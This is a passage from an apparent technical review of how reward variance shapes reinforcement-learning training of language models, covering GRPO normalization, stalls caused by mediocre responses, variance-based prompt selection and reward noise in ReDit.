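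*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues instead for normalization. It uses the variance of a prompt's rewards to estimate how sharply the gradient changes there, so dividing by the standard deviation allows larger steps where they are safe. In tests on GSM8K and MATH, normalization helped most in the middle of training, especially on harder problems. Those benchmarks have checkable answers, so the result does not conflict with the failures under noisy learned scores.

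### Mediocre responses and the choice of prompts

Shang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original analysis, later showed that reward variance at the start of training can be misleading. In one of their simulations, the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy is much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one, training on the gold reward initially makes it write the mediocre response almost every time. The variance then collapses and progress stalls. If a proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy avoids this stall and can learn to write the best response much sooner.

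The faster proxy has the lower variance at the start. For a policy that writes the mediocre response 94% of the time and bad ones nearly 6% of the time, the gold reward's variance is about 0.18 and the proxy's is close to zero. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which only sets a minimum time for each reward, but it means a developer can't pick the faster reward model by measuring variance once before training.

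Shang and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to obey two constraints at once. Giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at first, both schemes usually worked.

Other extensions use variance to choose prompts. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ has a reward variance of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a problem it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time. It is zero for a problem the policy always or never solves, so even an error-free reward teaches it nothing there. *MMR1* (2025) selects prompts with high variance and proves that the expected improvement from a basic policy gradient step has a lower bound proportional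 to the prompt's variance. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also directs more sampling to such prompts, but it treats the inverse cube root in Theorem 1 as the actual training time, when it is only a minimum.

*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards to increase their variance, and reports faster training and better results. This is a more doubtful use of the idea, because Theorem 1 can't explain the improvement. The variance in the theorem measures consistent differences between responses, whereas independent zero-mean noise doesn't change the expected gradient of an ordinary policy gradient method. In GRPO, noise can produce an update even when every response in a group would otherwise have the same reward, so the benefit may come from extra exploration.
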